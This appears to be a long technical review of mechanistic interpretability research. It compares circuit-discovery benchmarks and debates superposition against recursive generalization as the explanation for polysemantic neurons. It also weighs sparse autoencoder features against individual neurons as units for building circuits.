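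In a less extreme example, *CircuitKIT* compared methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. CDT found a circuit with a faithfulness score of 1.000 under zero ablation, but none of its top heads were in the published circuit. EAP's circuit scored 0.883 and recovered 60 percent of the published heads. This was a single run, and the published circuit came from a different kind of ablation, so it may not be directly comparable with CDT's. Still, a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the known mechanism.

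### A common benchmark

Having so many choices made it hard to compare methods across papers. In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests every method with the same prompts, models and scoring. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the test prompts are private.

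*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring and results of a competition on the MIB benchmark. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's edges. MIB plots faithfulness against circuit size to calculate two scores. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

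CPR and CMD can lead to different conclusions about a method when its circuits outperform the model. Suppose the circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half. CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5 because the circuits' faithfulness is always 0.5 away from the model's value of 1. A method therefore does well on CPR by finding parts that help with the task, but to do well on CMD it has to match the model, including the parts that hold it back.

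These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The last row shows a competition entry that discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of prompts. It did well on CMD for most of the tasks it covered, but not for multiple choice in Llama. An entry that averaged the scores of four existing methods did best on CPR, reaching 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Arad and colleagues concluded there was "no clear winner", and many entries covered only a few of the tasks and models.

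IOI is nearly solved by this measure, even in a model with 8 billion parameters. On the harder science questions, existing methods do much better than random circuits but still leave a sizeable gap.

The two scores again ranked methods differently in a newer comparison. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) used twelve combinations of model and task to test a search method that accounts for interactions between components. The new method's values of 1 − CMD added up to 9.1 out of a possible 12, compared with 1.0 for a rival called MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. The paper's circuits consist of whole components and were scored on public test prompts, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

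MIB's second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a single variable, such as a city's continent. Researchers copy the supposed variable from a run on one city into a run on another and check whether the answer changes to the first city's continent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best earlier method succeeded 75 percent of the time for continents, averaged over layers, and a competition entry succeeded 84 percent of the time. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find a variable that the model doesn't use.

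Neither track tests whether anyone can explain what a circuit's parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that automated methods locate circuits, but explaining them still largely requires people. EAP can rank the edges for IOI in about a minute, but the ranking doesn't show that the S-inhibition heads pass on a position. Wang and colleagues learned that by designing sentences in which the name and the position pointed to different answers.

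## Why do some neurons respond to unrelated things?

The best-known polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Researchers call it 4e:55, after its layer and number. The label "cat or car" may be incomplete. If the pairing is arbitrary, a researcher who finds that the neuron responds to cats has no reason to check for cars, and one who finds both still can't tell whether it responds to a third thing. Checking a language model for dangerous behaviour by reading its neurons involves the same difficulty, because a neuron with a harmless label might do something else on rare inputs.

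Goh and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this neuron detected cats and cars separately, rather than a feature they share, such as the similar look of cat eyes and headlights. They concluded this because feature visualization had produced a complete cat head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

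### The argument for superposition

A language model could benefit from a separate feature for every city, surname and common programming error, but it has a limited number of neurons. Most of these features are absent from most inputs. For example, a page about Lisbon usually doesn't mention Ohio or a missing semicolon.

If each feature is a direction in the space of activations, a space with 10,000 dimensions can hold only 10,000 features at exact right angles to one another. Far more fit if the angles can be slightly off, and the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 or less, so measuring one feature picks up only about 1 percent of another. If 30 other features are present at full strength, their stray contributions partly cancel and come to about 0.05, compared with 1 for the feature itself. If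 10,000 others are present, the stray contributions are as large as the signal. Features can therefore overlap with little interference only when few are present at once.

If each neuron represented only one feature, most of this space would go unused. Training favors whatever reduces error, so it should produce overlapping features. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several. The best features to overlap are ones that rarely occur together, which would explain why a neuron might respond to both cats and cars.

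### A network small enough to check

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in a network whose features the researchers had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

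h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Training minimizes the average of

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much weight an error in that feature gets. In a real network, a feature's importance would depend on how much it helps with the task.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU lets it store more than m. For example, suppose there are two features and only one number to store them in. The network can store x₁ − x₂, then read a positive result as the first feature and a negative result as the second. If only one feature is present, the reconstruction is perfect, because the ReLU turns the other output's negative value into zero. If both are present, they partly cancel.

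Let the first feature have an importance of 1 and the second an importance of I, let each be present with probability p, and leave out the bias b. The average losses are:

- dropping the second feature: I × p / 3
- overlapping the two: (1 + I) × p² / 6

Overlapping two features causes errors only when both are present, so its loss depends on p², where p is the probability that each feature is present. Overlapping is better than dropping the second feature if p is below 2I / (1 + I), where I is the second feature's importance relative to the first. This threshold is about 18 percent if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, and 67 percent if it is half as important. So a feature is more likely to be stored if it is rare or important. When the researchers trained such models, the change from dropping a feature to overlapping it was sudden, and they called it a phase change.

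### Five features in two dimensions

In the paper's best-known example, a network has two dimensions in which to store five features of decreasing importance. With no sparsity, the trained network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores four features as two opposite pairs, each working like the pair above. At 90 percent, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

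Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. Directions two corners apart have a cosine of −0.81. If the first feature is present at strength 1 and the rest are absent, then before the ReLU the five outputs are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU removes the two negative values, but the two neighbours come out at 0.31 each instead of 0, for a total squared error of 0.19. If the network kept two features and dropped the other three, the error would be 0 when the feature present is one it kept and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.6 if all five are equally likely.

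With all features equally important and no bias, the comparison changes as more of them appear together:

| Features present at strength 1 | Average error, pentagon | Average error, three features dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Two | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| All five | 5 | 3 |

When all five are present, their directions cancel exactly and the network stores nothing at all.

The bias can remove the remaining error for a single feature. If the five arrows are about 20 percent longer and the bias is −0.45, the correct output is exactly 1 and the neighbours drop to zero. But the network then underestimates weaker features and outputs zero for any feature with a strength below 0.31. The bias also reduces the error from dropping a feature, because the network can output that feature's average value instead of zero.

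### From the toy to trained networks

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, and it identifies conditions under which this happens. The researchers suggested that real networks may be "noisily simulating" much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. Whether they are depends on how many features a real network uses and how rare those features are. The toy model can't settle this, because the researchers set both numbers themselves and nobody knows them for real networks.

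In the basic model, the stored numbers also don't pass through a nonlinearity, so they are more like coordinates of a transformer's residual stream than like neurons. But the paper found polysemantic neurons in versions that apply a nonlinearity to these numbers, including one that had to compute absolute values. This showed that a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them, at least in simple cases.

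The training data also differed from real data. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a follow-up from Anthropic, points out that the toy networks had unlimited data, so they could not memorize particular examples.

For explaining neurons like 4e:55, the most important limitation is that the features in the main toy experiments were independent and had nothing in common. Real features do have things in common, as when cats resemble foxes or "Philip" shares letters with "Philadelphia". A network short of neurons could therefore merge similar things, but most of the toy experiments had no similar features to merge.

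### Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip

Goh and colleagues had noticed in 2021 that CLIP's polysemantic neurons often combined things with a suspicious link. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The words in each group share letters, but the neurons also responded to other things connected with each word. The team called these neurons "conjoined", meaning that the concepts they respond to overlap superficially in one respect, here spelling, but otherwise have different associations.

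The team offered several possible reasons. A conjoined neuron could be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart. The words could also still be hard to distinguish in some pictures, such as those with very large lettering. Overlapping similar words might be an efficient way to represent more concepts, which would make conjoined neurons a form of superposition. The links could also be coincidences, since any two concepts can be compared in so many ways that some similarity is likely.

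### Recursive generalization

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the CLIP study and is now at the AI company Goodfire, turned this observation into a general explanation in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new responses during training that branch off from its existing ones, and further responses then branch off from those.

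In his main example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw only the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated, because they wouldn't know that the neuron got from one to the other through "diy".

Gao Yunyi (高允毅, 2026) gives a longer chain in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. A neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers could come to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

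Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He accepts that neurons respond to several things but denies that the combinations are arbitrary. If a neuron's responses branch off from one another, a researcher who knows some of them has an idea where to look for the rest.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to Gao, it activates positively for things such as pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat, and negatively for round faces, balls and wheels.

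This directly answers the 2021 argument based on whiskers. Feature visualization searches for whatever activates a neuron most, and InceptionV1's training set contains many cats and dogs, so the search can add whiskers or fur to a V shape even if the neuron mainly detects the shape. Cammarata's team adjusted the method to keep the search closer to the activations that real images produce, and looked at what inhibits the neuron.

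The fox and the fireboat are good evidence for the new reading, since neither is a cat or a car. But the reading also has to explain the neuron's response to cat legs, which the original researchers reported. A stronger test would compare many kinds of V shapes with cats and cars whose outlines don't form a V, and measure how much of the neuron's activation the shape alone predicts.

The car circuit in *Zoom In*, which Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, had been the main example of a network moving a feature into unrelated neurons. They thought later neurons could recover the car feature from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this, and that he has never seen another circuit of this kind.

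Gao reports that tracing gradients and running ablations led to a different explanation. The so-called dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. They seemed to detect dogs because the training set has far more dogs than cars. A car seen from the front also activates them, and their output contributes to separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs.

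### Retraining and squeezing the network

For years, almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

If a shortage of neurons had made the old layer unreadable, it should have done the same to the new one, which had the same number of neurons and learned from the same pictures. The result is good evidence that the shortage wasn't the main cause. The evidence is less direct for the original neurons, because they belong to a different network. To study those, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find. The new responses they developed were close to what they already detected.

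He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small models, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the large models had separate neurons for particular kinds. So neurons in the smaller models responded to broader categories rather than to unrelated things.

Gao describes a more extreme experiment that reduced one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information can't bypass it. All 10 neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings and replaced 10 detectors for curves at different angles.

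This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because curves appear in almost every photograph and the toy model shows that overlapping works badly for common features. *Toy Models of Superposition* also found that features which tend to occur together can merge into a single direction when dimensions are scarce. Curves at different angles often occur together, as in a circle, so a defender of superposition could have expected them to merge. A better test would shrink a layer whose features are rare and unrelated.

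### The audit of a language model

Two studies in 2023 suggested that most neurons in language models were very hard to interpret. Raters at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got zero, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

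For the new essay, Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". His preliminary estimates are:

| Share of neuron poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

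He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

These shares depend on several choices, which Cammarata discusses in a footnote. Counting weaker activations increases the number of related things a neuron responds to. The shares also depend on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. Cammarata included the numbers partly because early readers wanted at least a rough figure, and he warns against treating them as precise.

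Errors in the tools can also make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. One tool reported unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. Often the neuron was responding to contexts in which the next word was "boat", but the tool missed this connection because it used only the preceding text.

Focusing on strong activations could instead hide overlap between features. If a network spreads a feature over hundreds of neurons, each may respond to it only weakly, and an audit of strong activations would miss those responses even if together they carried useful information. In the samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small and he considered only strong activations.

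The jump from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure how much neurons have changed, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all differ. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure but had not yet published its results.

### Replies to the essay

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes reactions to the post from an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*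 (2026).

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. This doesn't conflict with the audit, because a researcher could correctly label 90 percent of neurons and still understand very little of how millions of them work together. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

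These objections mostly concern how much follows from the new results. None of them supports the cat-and-car reading of 4e:55 or the original reading of the car circuit. The essay has therefore weakened two famous examples of superposition more than it has weakened the general argument for it, which depends on the number of features and how rarely they occur.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream of a transformer that is using its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons, for four reasons:

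- Superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- When researchers split a small language model's weights into simple pieces, they found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

The second reason fits the structure of a transformer, whose layers all write to the same stream. The last reason comes from a single method, which could have missed some pieces. If Linsefors is right, the toy model describes something real, but researchers were wrong to use it to explain why neurons are hard to read.

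### What would tell the two explanations apart?

Both explanations allow a neuron to respond to several things, so finding another such neuron settles nothing. They lead to different expectations about other observations:

| Observation | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Things that share a neuron | rarely occur together, and need not be related | have a chain of similar cases connecting them |
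| A new response during training | can be unlike the existing ones | branches off from an existing one |
| Training with fewer neurons | more unrelated things per neuron | broader categories |
| Training from a new random start | often different, arbitrary combinations | combinations that still make sense |
| Use by later layers | weights that separate overlapping features | weights that make sense from what each neuron detects |

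The expectation about chains is the easiest to meet by chance. Someone who can link rapeseed to broccoli in a few steps can probably also link cats to cars. Goh and colleagues had already worried about coincidence. A fair test would give people a mix of real and random pairs of responses, unlabeled, and check whether they find shorter or more convincing chains for the real pairs.

Training snapshots provide a stricter test because they show the order in which a neuron's responses appeared. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", the proposed history would be wrong. Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons develop. To rule out superposition as the usual cause, researchers would need to track randomly chosen neurons this way and write down which branches they expect next before looking at later snapshots.

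If neurons' outputs overlapped arbitrarily, a neuron that fired for one concept would often also add an unrelated one to the residual stream, and other neurons would have to cancel it. In later layers, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This favours Cammarata's view of what single neurons contribute, but it leaves open whether a network also stores features in combinations of neurons that no single label describes.

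## Should circuits be built from neurons or from learned features?

We can understand a circuit diagram only as well as we understand its parts. The two 2023 studies that gave neurons such low scores persuaded much of the field that neurons were the wrong parts to use, but both studies' headline numbers are harder to interpret than they look.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 of them. GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. About 1.7 percent of neurons scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for roughly half of the variation in activation. A neuron can score low because it has no simple explanation or because GPT-4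 wrote a poor one.

The median score of 0 out of 14 comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. A team member rated 162 neurons and learned features without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But only one person did the rating, and the score is weak evidence about large models because one would most expect neurons to respond to many kinds of text in a model that has only 512 of them.

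Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models whose neurons each respond to one kind of thing. In the extreme case they let only one neuron be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, and the team traced this to the training loss. Suppose each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature predicts a different next word, and the model has one neuron that can only be on or off.

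- If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A's word right and otherwise guesses among three words. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
- If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two words. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

The mixed neuron gives the better model. The team therefore stopped trying to train cleaner neurons and looked for better units inside ordinary models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

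A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x from the model, calculates a strength f for each feature on its learned list, and then rebuilds x from the features:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x′ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the features' directions, each of length 1. The matrix W_e and the two biases are also learned. The list usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Training minimizes

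loss = |x − x′|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

For a layer with two neurons, an autoencoder might have three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activations on some text are 3 and 4, the autoencoder could rebuild them exactly with the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or with the third feature alone at strength 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the pair and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

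The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. Lowering the third feature from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so 4.95 gives a lower loss than the correct value. With λ at 1, the best strength is 4.5 and the rebuilt activations are 2.7 and 3.6. A sparser description is therefore less accurate, even when the direction is exactly right.

Other methods can search more thoroughly than an autoencoder for the best combination of features. Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods might recover information that the model itself can't access. This is less likely with an autoencoder, because its encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

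### What autoencoders found

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from the one-layer model. They focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features, 168 of which did not fire on any of 100 million examples.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activated this feature and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. No neuron responded to Arabic in this way. A search of every neuron's top 20 examples found only one example containing Arabic, so anyone studying this model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

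Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is better evidence than the examples, because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on how the model uses them. A closely matching feature (correlation 0.91) also appeared in a second model trained from a different random start.

The team had picked the Arabic feature because it is easy to check. The median rating for features in general was 12, though each rating covered a slice of a feature's activation range rather than the whole feature. Features had a smaller advantage over neurons in an automated test, in which Claude read an explanation of a unit and judged whether the unit made particular tokens more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, and guessing would have scored 50 percent.

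In 2024 Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with lists of up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they found features for security flaws in code, flattery and deception. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. But about 65 percent of the features in the 34-million-feature list never fired. The list was also incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the list had features for only about 60 percent of them.

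### What the features miss or add

An autoencoder's output never quite matches the activations it replaces. In the one-layer model, running the rest of the model on the rebuilt activations kept 79 percent of the MLP layer's benefit, and the autoencoder with the most features kept 94.5 percent.

Percentages like these can make a lot of damage look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 12 when a researcher zeroes the activations, and is 2.5 with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder has recovered 95 percent of the loss. But a rise of 0.5 means that the correct token typically gets about 40 percent less probability, which is a large decline for a good language model. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model predicting about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth,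 of the compute. Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to convert the rise in loss into compute properly. A circuit usually needs autoencoders at several layers, which could raise the loss further.

Researchers who build circuits from features often add an error term, which holds whatever part of the model's activations the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The features and the error term then add up to the original activations, but nobody can interpret the error term.

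The features also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as the length of the feature list. In a longer list, one broad feature often splits into many narrow ones. One of Bricken and colleagues' lists has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A narrow feature can also absorb some of a broader one's cases. The broad feature then stops firing on those cases, and its label becomes wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For instance, the Arabic feature doesn't fire on some occurrences of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature fires on exactly those occurrences.

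In the worked example, even if the model uses two separate features at strengths 3 and 4, the penalty rewards the autoencoder for learning a third feature that represents both. Sparsity is an assumption about how the model works, and training enforces it whether or not it is correct.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama model, changing only those weights. When each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, only around 30 percent of the features were shared. So not every feature can be expected to reappear in a second model the way the Arabic feature did.

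A harsher check is to run the method on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to human emotions. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling their model's weights. The autoencoder still found features for single tokens, and others that fired on arbitrary-looking pieces of code or LaTeX. The team couldn't make much sense of the latter, and concluded that training had added real structure. Both results are reasons to distrust a feature supported only by a tidy set of examples.

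The most damaging result for the method came from a practical test, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025. An ordinary linear probe trained on the raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than autoencoder features did, especially for kinds of request missing from the training data. The team announced that it would give this research a lower priority, but Anthropic was still publishing new variants of the method in June 2026, including one that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

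### A fairer comparison for neurons

Some of the evidence that circuits are smaller when built from features than from neurons came from comparisons with the wrong baseline. Earlier studies treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, as neurons. These coordinates need not mean anything, and the same is true of the coordinates of the residual stream itself.

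In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits directly from neurons. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do". The team estimated each neuron's effect on the relative probability of the two verbs, kept the neurons with the largest effects and set the rest to their average values. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

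Circuits made of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed that gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's effect. Integrated gradients, the usual method, needs several derivatives and is noisy in a deep model. Their alternative, RelP, holds the attention patterns, the normalization scale and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed at their values for the current text. The model then behaves linearly, so a single derivative is enough. They used this simplified model only to choose the neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

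About 200 neurons were enough to keep nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing those neurons destroyed nearly all of it. The comparison somewhat favored the features, because their circuits could include the error term. Additional tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

Subject-verb agreement is an easy case because it depends on one distinction, singular or plural, and the sentences follow four templates. But the team also found small groups of neurons for the steps in a question about cities, states and capitals, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them. Neurons can therefore form compact circuits, but these results don't yet show how many neurons in a large model have a useful description.

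### Goodfire's case for neurons

Tigges and colleagues took up that question in November 2026, in a technical companion to Cammarata's October essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers described three ways neurons could have turned out to be hopeless, and tested each.

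The ablation kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer, for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, which is evidence against meaning being spread thinly over many weakly active neurons.

However, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the test left it fully switched on. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons once the shared expert counts, or 12 percent if all the neurons compete in a single ranking. That is still a minority. The more serious problem is what happens as models grow. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within the same 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

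| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts are consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because a circuit for agreement has to explain only why the model prefers one verb form to another, with everything else held at its average. Predicting the whole next token involves grammar, topic, style and facts. But 286,000 neurons for one token is far too many for a person to read, even if every neuron has a perfect label.

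Dividing a model into experts may also make its neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to their expert. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

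The second worry was that a neuron might do too many different things to describe briefly. For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it on a given text and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were still clearly polysemantic.

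Grouping by function makes neurons look cleaner than grouping by topic would, because two texts about unrelated subjects count as one mode if the model uses the neuron the same way in both. This is a sensible choice for building circuits. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the text instead. One AI agent proposes broad explanations of a neuron, others split them into separate meanings, and another checks the wording against the neuron's activations and revises it.

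### How good are the descriptions?

The third worry was that no description of a neuron would be precise enough to predict anything. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, then tested each description in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read the description and decided whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text, which is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires for Colorado, a judge with the vague description "American states" would also do well, because few random passages mention any state. A passage about Utah would test the description much better. Bricken and colleagues had similarly criticized OpenAI's study, whose scoring mostly tested whether an explanation could separate large activations from zero.

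The figure also depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires strongly in 1 passage out of 1,000. Among 100,000 passages, the judge will find 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its positive answers will be right. A description can pass this test and still be useless for finding the neuron's activations in ordinary text.

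The simulation test is harder because the description has to predict how strongly a neuron fires and on which tokens. A simulator uses the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and these estimates replace the real values. Switching the neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and the test measures how much of this damage the estimates undo. They undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone.

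The 73 percent is a share of the damage that could be reversed, rather than all of it. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that increase could be reversed, the simulation would have reversed about 0.0058. The test also covers only strong activations. A good result for one simulated neuron doesn't show what would happen with thousands at once, when small errors could build up from layer to layer.

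Bricken and colleagues had suggested the same test for learned features in 2023, but nobody had done it because of the cost. They calculated that simulating 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at the time.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but went back to the reasons for doing interpretability at all. One was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text could fail in exactly those situations, and high average scores wouldn't reveal it.

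### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most of these tests measure what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic's Fellows program, looked instead at the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron that fires in seemingly unrelated contexts may still have one simple effect.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards "John". An earlier automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention the name.

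This helps explain why neurons can score so badly on one measure and so well on another. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1 percent or less is for neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once. Avoiding such overlap is a much weaker requirement than having one meaning everywhere, but it may be enough for a circuit, which explains one case at a time.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. A researcher can therefore compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20 without first learning a translation between the layers.

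Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally stood for concepts related to it, so a person could follow how the model reached its answer. This had seemed hopeless because each fact is spread over so many neurons. Being able to follow the answer doesn't make the fact easy to delete, since removing one of several paths to it leaves the others.

### Choosing a unit

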